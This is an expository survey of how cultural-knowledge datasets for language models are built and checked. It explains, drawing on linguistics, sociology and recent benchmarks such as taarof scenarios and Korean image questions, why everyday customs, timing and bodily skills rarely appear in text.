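Sampling further reduces the number of comments that mention a given custom. Shi and colleagues identified 2.6 million Reddit comments about culture but processed a random 528,000 of them to save computing time. If 20 of the 2.6 million comments had mentioned some custom, the sample would contain about four of them on average. The custom would usually fall below the minimum of five, even though the full collection had enough comments to meet it.

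The resulting dataset is only a rough model of a culture. One incident can prompt thousands of comments, and people write about customs they have never witnessed. It is also unclear how to count occurrences of a custom such as not tipping.

### Asking a model to write the statements

Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum used GPT-3.5, which was trained on a very large body of text, in the hope of covering more cultures and topics. They gave it a concept, such as chopsticks, and it generated statements about what different cultures think of it or do with it. They also gave it a culture, such as Japan, and it generated both the concepts and the statements. They then used the new concepts and cultures from this first round as prompts for a second. Each prompt included five examples that compared cultures, such as rice being a staple in East Asia and a side dish in Europe.

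The initial collection contained 581,563 statements. Simple filters removed statements that were too long or too short, had more than one sentence, or were about vague groups such as "some parts of Asia". Clustering then reduced the remaining 507,780 statements to 167,396. The whole process took less than five hours and cost about $112.

Each MANGO statement also has a frequency, which is the number of times GPT-3.5 produced some version of it, not a count of comments. For example, the statement that tipping is uncommon in Japan has a frequency of 9. MANGO sets no minimum frequency, so it can keep a statement that the model produced only once.

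The exclusion argument applies less directly to a collection like MANGO, since GPT-3.5's output may include customs that the model learned from the way people write. But the prompts elicit generalizations about how one culture differs from another, which is the kind of statement that travelers and guidebooks make. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily find out which kind of statement is more common in MANGO. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they cannot trace a statement to its source, and that GPT-3.5's undocumented training data may have systematic gaps.

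Pham and colleagues began by combining ten social factors, including the speakers' ages, their relationship, the place and the topic, into descriptions of possible conversations among Americans, Britons, Canadians, Indians, Afghans or Chinese. They then trained a classifier, partly on ChatGPT's judgments of plausibility, to remove implausible combinations. They give two colleagues discussing school life at a restaurant as one example of an implausible situation, but this seems ordinary for colleagues who have children.

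ChatGPT then wrote about five norms for each of the 28,804 remaining situations, following templates such as "In [X] culture, it is good to do action [Y]". Pham and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each culture. They then asked ChatGPT whether each norm was valid and kept the norm if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.85.

Starting from situations could reveal customs that travelers rarely mention, such as how a subordinate apologizes to a boss. But the templates cover only conduct that someone would recommend, and much everyday behavior is neither recommended nor discouraged. Pham and colleagues also found that ChatGPT often ignored some of the social factors and wrote overly general norms.

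### How the builders checked the results

All five teams asked people to judge samples of the finished statements. The table gives one main result for each.

| Collection | Final size | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANDLE | 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters | Whether the claim was plausible | 1.50 out of 2 |
| CultureAtlas | 127,000 sentences | Whether the claim was a correct statement about a culture | 93.2 percent passed |
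| CultureBank | 11,754 TikTok and 11,236 Reddit records | Whether related information existed online | 93.3 percent for TikTok, 94.0 percent for Reddit |
| MANGO | 167,396 statements | Whether the claim represented cultural knowledge | 1.53 out of 2 |
| Multicultural Norm Base | 155,929 norms | Whether the norm was correct | 3.83 out of 5 |

The results are respectable, but some of the checks were small or loose. Fung and colleagues had five judges assess ten random samples for each processing step. MANGO's judges agreed with each other only modestly, and about a fifth said they were unfamiliar with the cultures in question. For the Multicultural Norm Base, Pham and colleagues report in one place that each culture had a single annotator and in another that five native workers scored each norm. In that dataset, British norms scored lowest for correctness, at 3.16 out of 5.

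Several of the checks also select for the same things as the filters. Shi and colleagues could not easily verify what people reported about themselves, so they asked whether someone could trace the claim on the internet. A true statement would fail if nobody had written about its subject. Their annotators also rated whether each record offered a meaningful insight or a generic one, and 84.5 percent of the TikTok records passed. The CultureAtlas guidelines likewise count a statement as poor if it is not specific to a culture.

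The judges saw only statements that came out of the pipeline. Their ratings are evidence that most of those statements are reasonable, but they cannot show what is missing. Finding that out would require a separate list of what people in the culture do.

### What newer datasets do differently

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were relying less on a single automatic search. In their survey of dataset papers, Chakraborty and colleagues identify two common methods. In one, people with cultural expertise write or check items based on books, local websites and similar sources. In the other, a language model expands or organizes material that people have supplied or will verify. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025) combines items from the public database Wikidata, model-written items that people have validated, and items from local communities, who were asked for what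 the other methods missed or what matters to them.

Other new datasets hide the cultural information, so a model has to infer it. *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (2025) begins with answers to survey questions and has a language model rewrite dialogue so that characters reveal their values through anecdotes. In one example, a character's statement that there are no robberies in the area becomes a remark that car break-ins are common in other counties. *CCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark built around health questions, checks that a reader could confidently infer a person's attitude to a norm from the conversation alone, and flags any explicit mention of nationality, religion or ethnicity.

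These conversations resemble ordinary life more than a list of customs does. However, a norm embedded in a story can still be one that people discuss openly. The robbery example, for instance, starts from a question that a survey designer had already thought to ask.

The same is true of *CRISP* (2026), which places norms in particular situations and tests whether a model responds appropriately. Its 1,629 norms come from three earlier resources. One contains explicit norms, and for the other two a language model derives each norm from a question and its correct answer. A custom missing from those resources cannot appear in the new questions.

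*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracts statements from language models, as MANGO did, but links actions to intentions and consequences in "if–then" chains. These chains can represent how one step in a custom leads to another, so they may preserve some of the sequence that a single assertion loses. However, the model still has to put each step into words.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* comes closer to testing habits that people don't discuss. The researchers generated 4,992 conversations in which small cues suggest where a user comes from, and removed any accompanying images that contained explicit text or strong cultural signals. People from the ten countries in the dataset then played the part of the chatbot to check that the cues were sufficient. Most of the concepts tested have a correct answer, such as which unit of distance to use, so the researchers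 did not need to find a comment about the custom. They left Britain out of the questions on distance and size because people there mix metric and imperial units.

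## Why people discuss some practices and leave others unmentioned

No extraction rule can recover a custom that nobody has written about, and people leave customs unmentioned for several reasons. Speakers struggle to notice and describe some features of their own speech. Other habits are so familiar that mentioning them would sound odd. A person may also follow a norm for a lifetime without learning it as a rule. Scholars have based a separate explanation on each of these observations, and the explanations predict different gaps in written records.

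### Silverstein's three conditions

In a 1981 paper called "The Limits of Awareness", Silverstein thought that how accurately people can report a feature of their own speech depends largely on the feature. In his account, people do best with forms that meet three conditions, which Zuckerman and Enfield explain using his examples. Forms that don't meet these conditions are harder to report, but not impossible.

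One condition is that the form refers to something ("unavoidable referentiality"). A French speaker signals how formal a relationship is by choosing between "tu" and "vous", the familiar and polite words for "you". The chosen word also refers to the listener, so anyone who can find the word for "you" in the sentence has found the signal.

The "r" in New York speech can go unnoticed because the sound alone does not refer to anything. Labov visited three New York department stores and asked for directions so that the staff would say "fourth floor". Staff at Saks, the most expensive of the three, pronounced the "r" most often. A customer looking for the shoes could understand the answer without noticing how the attendant pronounced it.

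Another condition is that the form presupposes something in the context that people can check independently ("relative presupposition"). "This" and "that" presuppose a thing to point to. The attendant's "r", by contrast, establishes that the speaker belongs to a certain group of American English speakers, and the customer may have no other evidence of that. "Vous" is in between, because French speakers can usually check whether they are talking to a stranger or a boss, but switching to "tu" can also make a relationship closer.

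Finally, the form should be one continuous stretch of speech that is meaningful as a unit ("continuous segmentability"). "Vous" is a word, so a speaker can quote it. The English past continuous is harder to quote because its two parts, "was" and "-ing", are separated by the verb stem, as in "was walking". The "r" in "floor" is continuous but not a meaningful unit.

Silverstein compared two languages to support his argument. Speakers of Dyirbal, an Australian language, used a special vocabulary around certain relatives, such as a mother-in-law. They readily discussed it with the linguist R. M. W. Dixon and could debate which words belonged to it. Speakers of Wasco-Wishram Chinookan, a Native American language that Silverstein himself studied, can alter a word to make the thing it names seem bigger or smaller. One woman used the "bigger" form of a word while gossiping, but gave the neutral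 form when Silverstein asked her to repeat what she had said. Another thought the "smaller" forms "sounded kinda cute" and could not produce them on request, although her everyday speech was full of them.

The gossip is somewhat ambiguous evidence, because someone who has just been rude about a neighbor has a social reason not to repeat it to a linguist. The woman who liked the cute forms had no obvious reason to hold back, so her difficulty is more convincing evidence.

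### The reply from Laos

Zuckerman and Enfield found that people who live a few miles apart and speak similar languages have different limits on what they discuss. If these limits came from what speakers can notice, they should be roughly the same. The study took place in the Nakai-Nam Theun watershed in central Laos, where villagers speak Kri, Saek, Bru, Lao and Vietnamese in various combinations, and most can hold a conversation in at least two. In all five languages, the pitch or voice quality of a syllable can distinguish one word from another. On Silverstein's account, tone, the use of pitch for this purpose, should be hard to discuss because a tone does not refer to anything and speakers cannot quote it separately from its syllable.

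Yet the villagers discuss such differences easily because they have the terms "heavy" and "light" for sounds. A heavy sound tends to have a falling pitch, a breathy voice or a catch in the throat at the end. People use the terms to contrast words or whole dialects. A Kri man named Baaj told the researchers that every language has heavy and light sounds. The terms are vague, and people do not always agree on how to apply them. Seven speakers were asked whether the phrase "where are you going" differed in heaviness between two dialects of Kri. All seven understood the question, but six said that it did and one said that the two versions were the same.

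In much of the rest of Laos, that conversation would be hard to start. Standard Lao has five tones, but according to Zuckerman and Enfield, Lao has no way to ask how many, and people without linguistic training could not answer. In Nakai, a town just outside the watershed, two Lao speakers did not recognize "heavy" and "light" as terms for sounds. Lowland speakers call angry speech "heavy" and contrast it with "sweet" speech.

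Literacy helps less than one might expect, because people learn to write Lao words correctly without learning how the spelling system marks tone. The system is accurate, but it relies on a complicated combination of tone marks, consonant classes and vowel lengths.

These speakers do hear the tones, though. They use them all day and joke about how people from other cities pronounce them. In neighboring Thailand, where the language is closely related, a comedy film has a song in which some men try to say that they came as a group of four. The line comes out obscene because the word for "four" differs only in tone from an obscene verb, and listeners have to notice the tone to get the joke.

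Zuckerman and Enfield therefore locate the limit in joint attention, because a speaker may notice something and still have no good way to draw someone else's attention to it. They call bringing something into joint attention "thematization" and distinguish two ways of doing it.

In presentational thematization, a speaker produces something in a way that draws attention to it, such as saying "exquisite" with an exaggerated final "t". A Saek speaker named BuaLaj did something similar when the researchers asked him to repeat a phrase meaning "healthier". His third attempt lasted 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the same phrase in an ordinary sentence, and he dipped his head as the pitch fell. He also corrected their pronunciation by contrasting two versions, in the pattern "it's this, not that".

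It is harder to present something that does not occur apart from its surroundings. A speaker cannot produce a tone without some sound to carry it. Zuckerman and Enfield compare this to pointing at an apple's bitterness, which is harder than pointing at the apple. Linguists sometimes solve the problem by asking people to hum or whistle a word, which removes the consonants and vowels and leaves the tone.

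In referential thematization, a speaker names or describes the thing, as the villagers do with "heavy" and "light". The sound need not be present, and the speaker need not know how to make it. One man who spoke Kri as a second language could not give a word's equivalent in another dialect, but he knew the two versions differed in heaviness. A name also lets people generalize, as in "Vietnamese has six tones". Each use of the name makes the next one easier to understand, so people tend to talk more about topics that have been discussed before.

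The distinction has a consequence for written data that Zuckerman and Enfield do not discuss. A transcript would preserve very little of what BuaLaj shows when he stretches a syllable, and presumably very little of what a grandmother shows when she folds a dumpling and says "like this". Projects such as CANDLE and CultureAtlas keep only general claims, which require referential thematization. Their datasets would therefore leave out much of what people teach by demonstration, even when the teaching is deliberate.

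Names can also overcome the difficulties that Silverstein described. People say residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, "drop their Rs". The letter gives English speakers a way to refer to a sound that does not meet his conditions. But letters can also mislead people. English speakers often say their language has five vowels, although most dialects have around twelve simple vowels and eight diphthongs.

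Silverstein's evidence also fits this account. Dyirbal had names for the everyday vocabulary and the mother-in-law vocabulary, which Dixon could use when he questioned people. But Wasco-Wishram speakers had no name for the contrast Silverstein was asking about.

The study in Laos is good evidence that people can talk easily about forms that fail Silverstein's conditions, but weaker evidence that awareness does not matter. Tone distinguishes words in these languages, so everyone has to hear it to understand speech, which is not true of a regional accent. A shared name alone would probably not have helped Esther R., who could not hear how the Pittsburgh vowel differed from the standard one. Zuckerman and Enfield accept that limits on what people notice may be part of the explanation.

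It is also hard to say how much of the villagers' fluency comes from the terms. The villagers are unusually multilingual, and many of the men are proud of it. Comparing languages may have drawn their attention to these sounds first and led them to adopt the terms later.

### What is too obvious to say

People rarely write that they breathed today, even though breathing is easy to describe. The usual explanation is Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle of saying no more than the listener needs. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) tested how far writing differs from real life by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

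| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

Murder appears in the text about four times as often as breathing, and lateness about 15 times as often as punctuality. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" occur 18.5 million times, compared with 47,000 for the equivalent phrases about spleens, although nearly everybody has both. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes are mentioned more than twice as often.

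The counts are crude. "Was late" matches sentences about the hour as well as about people, and the crashes people wrote about did not all happen in the United States or in 2006. But only enormous errors of this kind could explain why the counts show fewer mentions of breathing than of murder.

Gordon and Van Durme think people try to be interesting as well as following Grice's maxim, which alone would lead them to always leave out the most familiar facts. Writers mention expected facts if they care about them, as when a report on a forest fire lists the homes it destroyed. They omit unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. Genre matters too, since sports reporters and encyclopedia writers differ on what is worth reporting.

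By this reasoning, weddings should be well documented everywhere, even though everyone in a culture knows how they go. The likeliest gaps are in conduct that is both expected and dull, such as how people hand over money in a shop. Gordon and Van Durme add that some knowledge may never appear in text at all because people acquire it before they can talk, such as the fact that solid objects tend to keep their shape. (Language models of a few years ago overcame reporting bias only in part, according to research that Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Event knowledge in large language models*.)

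What counts as obvious depends on the listener. A Tokyo resident who would never tell a neighbor to take off her shoes may well tell a foreign guest to do so. Parents spend years telling children things that adults don't need to be told, though they mostly do this in speech rather than writing. If people leave a practice unmentioned only because it seems obvious, they can describe it as soon as they meet someone who doesn't know it.

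The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a deeper kind of silence in *Outline of a Theory of Practice*, which draws on his fieldwork among the Kabyle people of Algeria. Grice's speaker knows a fact and assumes that the listener knows it too, but Bourdieu was interested in arrangements that people do not see as one possibility among several, such as a traditional division of work between men and women. He called this experience of a social order as natural "doxa", and wrote that what is essential "goes without saying because it comes without saying".

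Doxa ends when a crisis, or contact with people who live differently, makes an alternative thinkable. Critics then say that things could be otherwise, and defenders have to put into words what nobody had needed to defend. Bourdieu called the critics' position heterodoxy and the defenders' orthodoxy. On his account, a firm statement that a woman's place is in the home is a sign that somebody has begun to doubt it. A dataset of such statements would contain the norms people argue about but leave out the most secure ones.

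Bourdieu also thought that this silence helps people who benefit from the existing order, a claim with no counterpart in Grice's maxim. The claim is hard to test because an arrangement that nobody questions and a habit that nobody finds interesting may both leave no trace in text. Researchers can often recognize doxa only after someone has challenged it.

### Norms that people do not hold as rules

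People may also leave a norm unmentioned because they have no rule to state, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They use a language model as a model of the human mind and propose that people usually act by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" Their theory distinguishes explicit norms from implicit ones.

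People can state explicit norms as rules, as they do in laws and proverbs. In the theory, a person stores such a rule in memory, and it affects a decision only if the person recalls it. Implicit norms also guide behavior, but people cannot state them precisely as a single rule. The standard example is how far apart to stand in conversation. Members of a culture largely agree on which cases are right or wrong but cannot give a consistent rule that explains their judgments. An implicit norm corresponds to the weights of the language model, the numbers that training gradually adjusts.

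Leibo and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary woman, Alice, who is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she is less likely to eat the apple. If she instead sees an apple and a plate, she does not need to remember a rule against eating plates. She would need to be told not to eat the plate only if it were edible.

An explicit norm can also become implicit with enough repetition. A child whose parents keep telling her to lower her voice indoors may do so as an adult without thinking of any rule. In such a case people did discuss the norm, but years earlier and probably at home.

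Asking people to explain an implicit norm may not reveal it, because they may make up a reason on the spot. Leibo and colleagues cite research on the Hadza of Tanzania, whose expert bow makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way", from which a researcher could learn very little about making bows.

However, people do sometimes comment when someone breaks an implicit norm. Leibo and colleagues define a norm by the approval and disapproval that maintain it, from frowns and gossip to prison. People who cannot say how far apart to stand may still complain that "he was standing way too close to me". This complaint states no general rule and names no culture, so CANDLE's filters would discard it on both grounds. Part of the gap in mined data about implicit norms may therefore come from filters that discard the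 kind of comment people do make.

No one has directly tested the theory on this point, since Leibo and colleagues support it mainly with experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes. They also assume that a model trained on enough text is a good stand-in for a culture's shared implicit norms, so the theory cannot show whether text contains those norms.

An observer who measures people's behavior can sometimes write down much of an implicit norm that those people could not state precisely themselves. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall published conversational distances for a group of middle-class Americans, with "personal" distance running from about one and a half to four feet. His figures do not show how people adjust for a noisy room or a close friend.

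### What contact and breaches bring out

On almost any of these accounts, contact with outsiders prompts people to comment on practices. An outsider lacks knowledge that locals take for granted, has different customs, and may stumble over sounds that locals produce without thinking. Zuckerman and Enfield note that several writing systems that mark tone arose from contact between speakers of different languages. Some outsiders were struggling to write unfamiliar sounds, while some speakers wanted to make their own language clearer to foreigners. Wartime travel drew Pittsburghers' attention to their own accent.

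But contact mainly draws attention to differences. If visitor and host both take off their shoes at the door, neither has a reason to mention it. A habit shared across a region may therefore go unmentioned even when people travel a lot within it. People who do comment on a custom also tend to describe how it differs from their own, as the tourist in Tokyo does when she writes about tips.

People mention departures from the norm even when no outsider is there to prompt them. Sentences such as "I hadn't slept in days" and "The tree had no branches" are worth writing because they report exceptions. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a reader can infer the normal case from such sentences, which is that people usually sleep at least once a day and trees usually have branches.

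In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students deliberately breach social norms by behaving at home as if they were lodgers. One student asked his mother, in front of her friends, whether she minded if he had a snack from the refrigerator. She answered that he had been eating snacks there for years without asking. The family had presumably never had a reason to mention this before. Other relatives reacted to the breach by asking whether the student was ill, which revealed much less about the norm.

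Because people comment on breaches, they write more about norms that are broken fairly often. Complaints about queue-jumping are easy to find, but hardly anyone writes about strangers sitting down uninvited at a family's dinner table, because it rarely happens. A norm that everyone follows may go unmentioned until someone like Garfinkel breaks it deliberately.

### Telling the explanations apart

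Each explanation leads to a different expectation about what the record will lack.

| Why people say little | What is likely to be missing | What would bring it into the record |
|---|---|---|
| The form is hard to pick out (Silverstein) | Accents, intonation and small changes of sound | A trained listener with recordings |
| People have no shared way to draw attention to it (Zuckerman and Enfield) | Things that people notice but have no name for | A name, or a recording of someone demonstrating |
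| Everyone already knows it (Grice, Gordon and Van Durme) | Expected and dull events | A listener who does not know |
| Nobody sees an alternative (Bourdieu) | Arrangements that nobody disputes | A crisis, a challenge or contact with another way of life |
| People do not hold it as a rule (Leibo and colleagues) | The general rule, but not every reaction to a breach | Many judgments of particular cases |

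More than one row can apply to the same practice. Conversational distance is familiar, it has no everyday unit of measurement, and people learn it mostly by example.

Asking people directly can help distinguish some of the reasons they leave a practice unmentioned. If someone in Tokyo can say at once that guests take off their shoes, the custom went unmentioned only because it was obvious. Lowland Lao speakers often cannot describe a tone even when a linguist asks about it, so obviousness does not explain their silence. They can usually produce a pair of words that shows the difference, which suggests that they notice it but lack a way to refer to it.

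Explanations also differ on how soon people could start discussing a practice they now leave unmentioned. If a form's own properties make it hard to discuss, it should remain so for as long as people use it. If people lack only a name for it, discussion could spread within a few years of somebody coining one. The popular dictionary of Pittsburghese appeared 15 years after the term did, which fits Zuckerman and Enfield's account fairly well. But Pittsburghers had begun to notice their accent before the term existed, so the name may have resulted partly from that attention.

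Cases are hardest to diagnose when people answer readily but wrongly. Dennis C., for example, attributed his own Pittsburgh vowel to people in the hills. Anyone who judged him only by how easily he talked would have thought him a good source.

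## What kinds of cultural knowledge go missing

Collections of cultural statements contain a lot about New Year celebrations and very little about how people end a phone call. Festivals are easy to write about because they have names and dates. So are signature foods, which visitors ask about and locals are proud of. Etiquette for visitors is often written down because a foreigner's mistake prompts somebody to explain the rule. People discuss values mainly when they disagree about them, and survey designers learn little from a question that everyone in a country would answer the same way.

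Benchmarks have a similar slant. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) closely examined 20 benchmarks that they picked by hand. Most of the prominent ones treated culture either as facts to recall, such as foods and holidays, or as attitudes that a survey can measure. The sample covers only part of the field, but a broader review of 127 papers, *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), shows a similar pattern. It lists about 40 papers on datasets about values (including bias and hate speech), 19 on norms and morals, and only 3 on communicative goals, such as how people apologize or persuade.

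Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, complain that many test questions invite the kind of answer a tourist would give. Some of their examples come from BLEnD, a popular benchmark of everyday knowledge. Its builders had native speakers write questions about their own country, then swapped in the names of other countries. One resulting question was "What do people do to celebrate New Year's Day in Greece?" Another was about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

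Listing what such collections lack is harder because nobody has an inventory of everything that members of a culture know. Researchers have measured what gets left out of text for a few kinds of knowledge. For most kinds, they have inferred a gap in the data from models' failures, although models can also fail for other reasons.

### Defaults of daily life

Orange bags along rural roads in South Korea hold sand for use when it snows. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) report in *What Users Leave Unsaid* that models shown a picture of these bags mistook them for road safety markers or wasp traps. They write that any native Korean driver would have known what the bags were.

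The picture is part of a benchmark of 653 questions that people had posted with images on Korean websites. Choi and colleagues selected them from 86,052, filtering out the others, including those that strong models could already answer. People who post such questions leave a lot out ("How do I remove this?"), so the researchers also produced a version of each question that spelled out the missing context. This raised the scores of two leading models of 2025, GPT-5 (from 48.0 to 57.6 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 48.5 to 56.7 percent).

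Another language model then assigned a single root cause to each error that six of the models made.

| Root cause | Original questions (3,164 errors) | Rewritten questions (2,834 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 86.6% | 79.8% |
| Missing cultural knowledge | 12.7% | 19.0% |
| Misunderstood Korean | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The number of cultural errors rose from about 400 to about 540 when the questions were made clearer, so the cultural share did not rise only because other errors were removed. The models can hardly have lost knowledge about Korea between the two versions. More likely, answers to the vague questions went wrong in several ways at once, and the judge classified them as reasoning errors until the questions were clarified. The shares therefore depend a good deal on how the judge chose between causes.

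In a pilot with 100 English questions, errors involving cultural knowledge made up only 2.7 percent of those that remained after rewriting. The questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with users in many countries, and may have required less local knowledge.

These figures measure what models get wrong. It is an inference that the training data lack the relevant knowledge. The sandbags are not a pure case of undiscussed practice, because their picture entered the benchmark through a question somebody had asked about it on a Korean site. Choi and colleagues also define cultural knowledge broadly, including subway signs and local brands. One example is a Korean folding phone that the models mistook for a Sony or a Nokia, although Koreans have certainly written about their phones.

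The clearest examples of cultural defaults are the ones nobody asks about. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), an article about software, lists tacit knowledge that people need to get around in a culture, including which type of store sells what. An American with a headache may buy aspirin at the supermarket, while a French shopper goes to a pharmacy, and neither is likely to write about it.

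People also leave out which country they are talking about. Branco and colleagues had nine Portuguese students write questions that anyone raised in Portugal could answer, phrased as in casual conversation and without naming the country. One example is "Who was the first king?" Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36 percent of the 327 questions correctly. With an added instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture, it answered 78 percent correctly. On a Portuguese version of BLEnD, whose questions tend to name the country, the same instruction made no difference.

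About two-thirds of Gemini's failures on the students' questions therefore came from missing the default rather than not knowing the fact. These failures are partly understandable, because most people who write in Portuguese are Brazilian. The students' guidelines also favored questions that chatbots got wrong, which would have lowered the scores.

Even this benchmark leaves out most of daily life. Branco and colleagues note that Portuguese people mainly live in buildings of three to seven floors, but do not want questions about it because the Portuguese do not regard it as part of their culture. That rule is reasonable for a test of what a group recognizes as its own, but it also means the test will omit whatever the group takes for granted.

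Gordon and Van Durme's counts of written mentions of breathing and blinking show that people underreport ordinary events in general when they write. Applying this to the defaults of a particular culture is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

### Timing, sound and gaze in conversation

People answer each other quickly. For *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), the linguist Tanya Stivers and colleagues used video recordings of natural conversations in ten languages to time the gap between yes-or-no questions and their responses. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. *Expanded transition spaces* reports a longer gap for Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, based on 62 questions and answers, but cautions against comparing the results directly because the methods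 differed.

| Language | Average gap between question and answer |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 ms |
| Average of the ten languages | 208 ms |
| Danish | 469 ms |
| Garrwa (separate study) | 750 ms |

Speakers of all ten languages tended to avoid both long silences and talking over each other. In all of them, people confirmed something faster than they denied it, and answered sooner if the questioner was looking at them.

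Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this is cultural. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* stresses how similar the languages are. A gap of 200 milliseconds is about the shortest time in which people can react to a signal they expect, and preparing a sentence from scratch takes well over a second, so listeners everywhere must start planning a reply before the other person has finished. Signers, who use a different channel, most often leave a gap of about the same length. *Turn‐Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed‐Hearing Dyads* instead treats the fine timing of replies as specific to a culture, and cites ethnographic reports that Italian speakers tolerate simultaneous speech more than English speakers do.

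Stivers and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two views. People may be so sensitive to tempo that a difference of a fraction of a second seems dramatic to them, which would explain why ethnographers have described conversational styles as fundamentally different. If so, explicit talk about timing exaggerates small differences. A traveler may write that people in some country leave long silences, and a dataset builder may record the claim, when those people pause only a quarter of a second longer.

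The loss has been measured most directly for the timing of turns in conversation. *The timing bottleneck* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) compared human transcripts with the output of five speech-to-text systems, using an hour of two-person conversation in each of six languages. In the human transcripts, about half of all turns began slightly before the previous one had ended. None of the systems represented any overlap, and they lost about one word in eight as a result.

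The systems were especially likely to miss short responses such as "mmhm", "oh" and "huh?", which listeners use to show whether they are following. Liesenfeld and colleagues then ran a simple program that labels what each utterance does, such as asking a question or agreeing. For the most common labels in the English conversations, counts from automatic transcripts differed from counts from human transcripts by 28 to 47 percent on average. The automatic transcripts underrepresented agreement and signs of listening, among other things.

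Speech recognition has improved since 2023, but a standard transcript, even a perfect one, lists turns one after another and omits the length of the pauses and the tone of voice. *Correctness, confidence, and context* points out that when a car is about to hit someone, the alarm in a bystander's voice matters more than whether the bystander shouts "hey" or "look out". In writing, an exclamation mark is a crude substitute for that alarm.

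Text probably contains little about ordinary gaze and the usual distance between people, but this is an inference. Writers mention a stare, or a man who stood too close on the bus, but have little reason to report that two people looked at each other about as much as usual.

Recordings can preserve much of this, but the public supply is small. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) puts the main public collections of conversation for training systems that listen and speak at the same time at about 5,000 hours. The collections it names are mostly in English or Mandarin. Companies hold much more, though outsiders cannot verify how much. Natural face-to-face recordings that also capture gaze and posture are even scarcer, according to *TEIDAN* (2026), which describes a new collection in Japanese and English. Some researchers generate artificial conversations instead. *A Harness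 for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) does this for English and Mandarin, and lists control of timing across languages as future work.

### Skills of the body

People write a lot about crafts, but the words leave out part of the skill. A bread recipe may include the instruction to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, and a beginner can read it many times without learning how the dough should feel. Sometimes the practitioners cannot put the missing part into words either, as with Hadza bow makers and some of the trade-offs in their designs.

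Spangher and colleagues consider it unclear whether language models can acquire every form of human tacit knowledge with current learning methods. For bodily skills, the gap in the data is inferred from how hard they are to describe. Surveys of cultural NLP are unlikely to reveal this gap because the field seldom studies such skills. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen include poems and other works of art in their classification of culture but leave out buildings and tools because, they say, NLP researchers do not work on them.

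### Knowing when a rule applies

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian would recognize the offer as *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, and insist on paying. Taarof also involves turning down things one wants and deflecting compliments.

Taarof has a name and is discussed in writing. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) identified 30 types of it in 15 academic and cultural references. It is harder to state when to use it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a boss who is getting coffee offers some to an employee, who should politely decline at first. In another, an employee who has brought a traditional tea to a meeting offers some to the chief executive, and declining could seem disrespectful. A rule such as "refuse the first offer" would get the second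 scenario wrong, even though both involve an offer of a drink at work.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five models on 450 scenarios and gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 from each of three groups. Heritage speakers have a family connection to the language but typically grew up elsewhere.

| Who responded | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
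| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Native speakers departed from the expected response almost one time in five when taarof was called for. The researchers had taken the expected responses from written references, so errors in those references may explain some of the departures. A standard classifier rated about 84 percent of the responses from one model, Llama 3, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42 percent of them met Persian expectations.

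When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. These 2024 models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that they did not use in English, so their low English scores do not show that taarof was missing from the training data. Further training on only 532 examples also improved Llama 3's performance considerably.

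Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, tried to separate knowing a custom from applying it. Seven small models averaged 76.7 percent on factual questions about Iran and 55.4 percent on questions about what was happening in a particular situation. Most also tended to accept whatever they read, and some accepted both "Standing up when elders arrive" and "Remaining seated for comfort when elders arrive", although only the first shows respect.

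Additional Persian text made this worse in the one pair of models that allowed a comparison. Llama 3.1 rejected 73 percent of the violations, while a version trained further on Persian rejected 30 percent. That version also accepted more of the correct behavior, so it had mostly become more likely to accept behavior of either kind.

The 21-point difference between fact and situation questions can't be attributed to missing judgment alone, because the two sets differ in other ways. In one situation, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon. The right answer depends on knowing that traditional Persian medicine classifies melon as a "cold" food, which is a fact that people state explicitly.

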